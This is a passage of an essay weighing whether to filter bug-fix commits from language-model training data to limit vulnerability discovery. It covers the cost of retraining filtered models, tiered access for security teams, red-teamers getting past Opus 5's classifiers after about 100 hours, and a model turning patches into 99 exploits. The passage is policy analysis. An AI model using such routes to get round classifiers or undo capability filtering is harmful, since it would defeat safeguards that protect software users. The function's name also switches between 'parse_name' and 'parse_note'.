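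One capable person would be enough to undo the filtering, because anyone who restored the ability for $100 could publish the result. The training data would be free. The $100 figure comes from models with a few billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost rises with model size, so undoing the filter in a large model would cost more. However, open models trained on commits already exist, so an attacker could use one of those instead of waiting for a filtered model and retraining it.

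A developer that keeps its weights private could also offer a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users, such as security teams, as Rathi and Radford suggest. The developer would not have to train the second model from scratch, because most of the effect of filtering appears early in training and adding the missing material back would take fairly little compute.

Anthropic already does something similar without filtering. Security professionals can apply for access with fewer restrictions, while everyone else uses the same model with stricter classifiers. This approach is easier to adjust than filtering, as the change between Fable 5 and Opus 5 shows, but people can sometimes trick classifiers. Testers completed one of the forbidden tasks after spending about 100 hours attacking Opus 5's classifiers. A filtered model would be less able to help with such tasks if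 its classifiers failed.

### What speaks against it

The most serious objection to filtering is that repair and variant analysis rely on the same lessons, as the fix to `parse_name` illustrates. Removing enough of these lessons to noticeably weaken one skill would probably harm the other.

A supporter of filtering could answer that artificial bugs and agent traces can restore much of the lost repair practice while giving a model less training in searching for unreported bugs. This is plausible, but no one has shown that the resulting model would be worse at finding them.

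Filtering would also weaken defenders. The maintainers of `parse_note` have the greatest need to find its flaw, and many important libraries depend on a few volunteers. Maintainers could apply for the complete model, but one who doesn't suspect a vulnerability has no reason to. She would benefit from a model that mentions the missing check while helping with something else. Meanwhile, attackers with enough money could train or buy an unfiltered model.

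However, finding a bug helps a defender only if someone fixes it and users install the new version. That can take months, as Project Zero's reports on slow phone updates showed. For software that users rarely update, a weaker public model could do more good than harm. But most of the code people write with AI models is new, and a warning can prevent a bug in that code before release.

The last objection to filtering is that an agent can read a project's commit history while it works. Claude found the Ghostscript bug this way. In the V8 test above, Anthropic gave each model the patch along with the vulnerable program, and Opus 5 turned those known bugs into 99 complete exploits. It would still have had those patches in its prompt if older ones had been removed from its training data.

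A filtered model might be less able to use what it reads. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* were easy for anyone who had the right abstract, but variant analysis requires understanding a fix and recognising the same mistake in code that looks different. A model that hasn't been trained on fixes could have trouble recognising the mistake, even if a person chose the seed commit for it.

O'Brien and colleagues mention that a company could turn this weakness into an advantage by keeping the removed knowledge in a database that its model can consult only for trusted users. That could work for a private collection of biology papers, but anyone who copies a public project with Git gets its full history, including its bug-fix commits.
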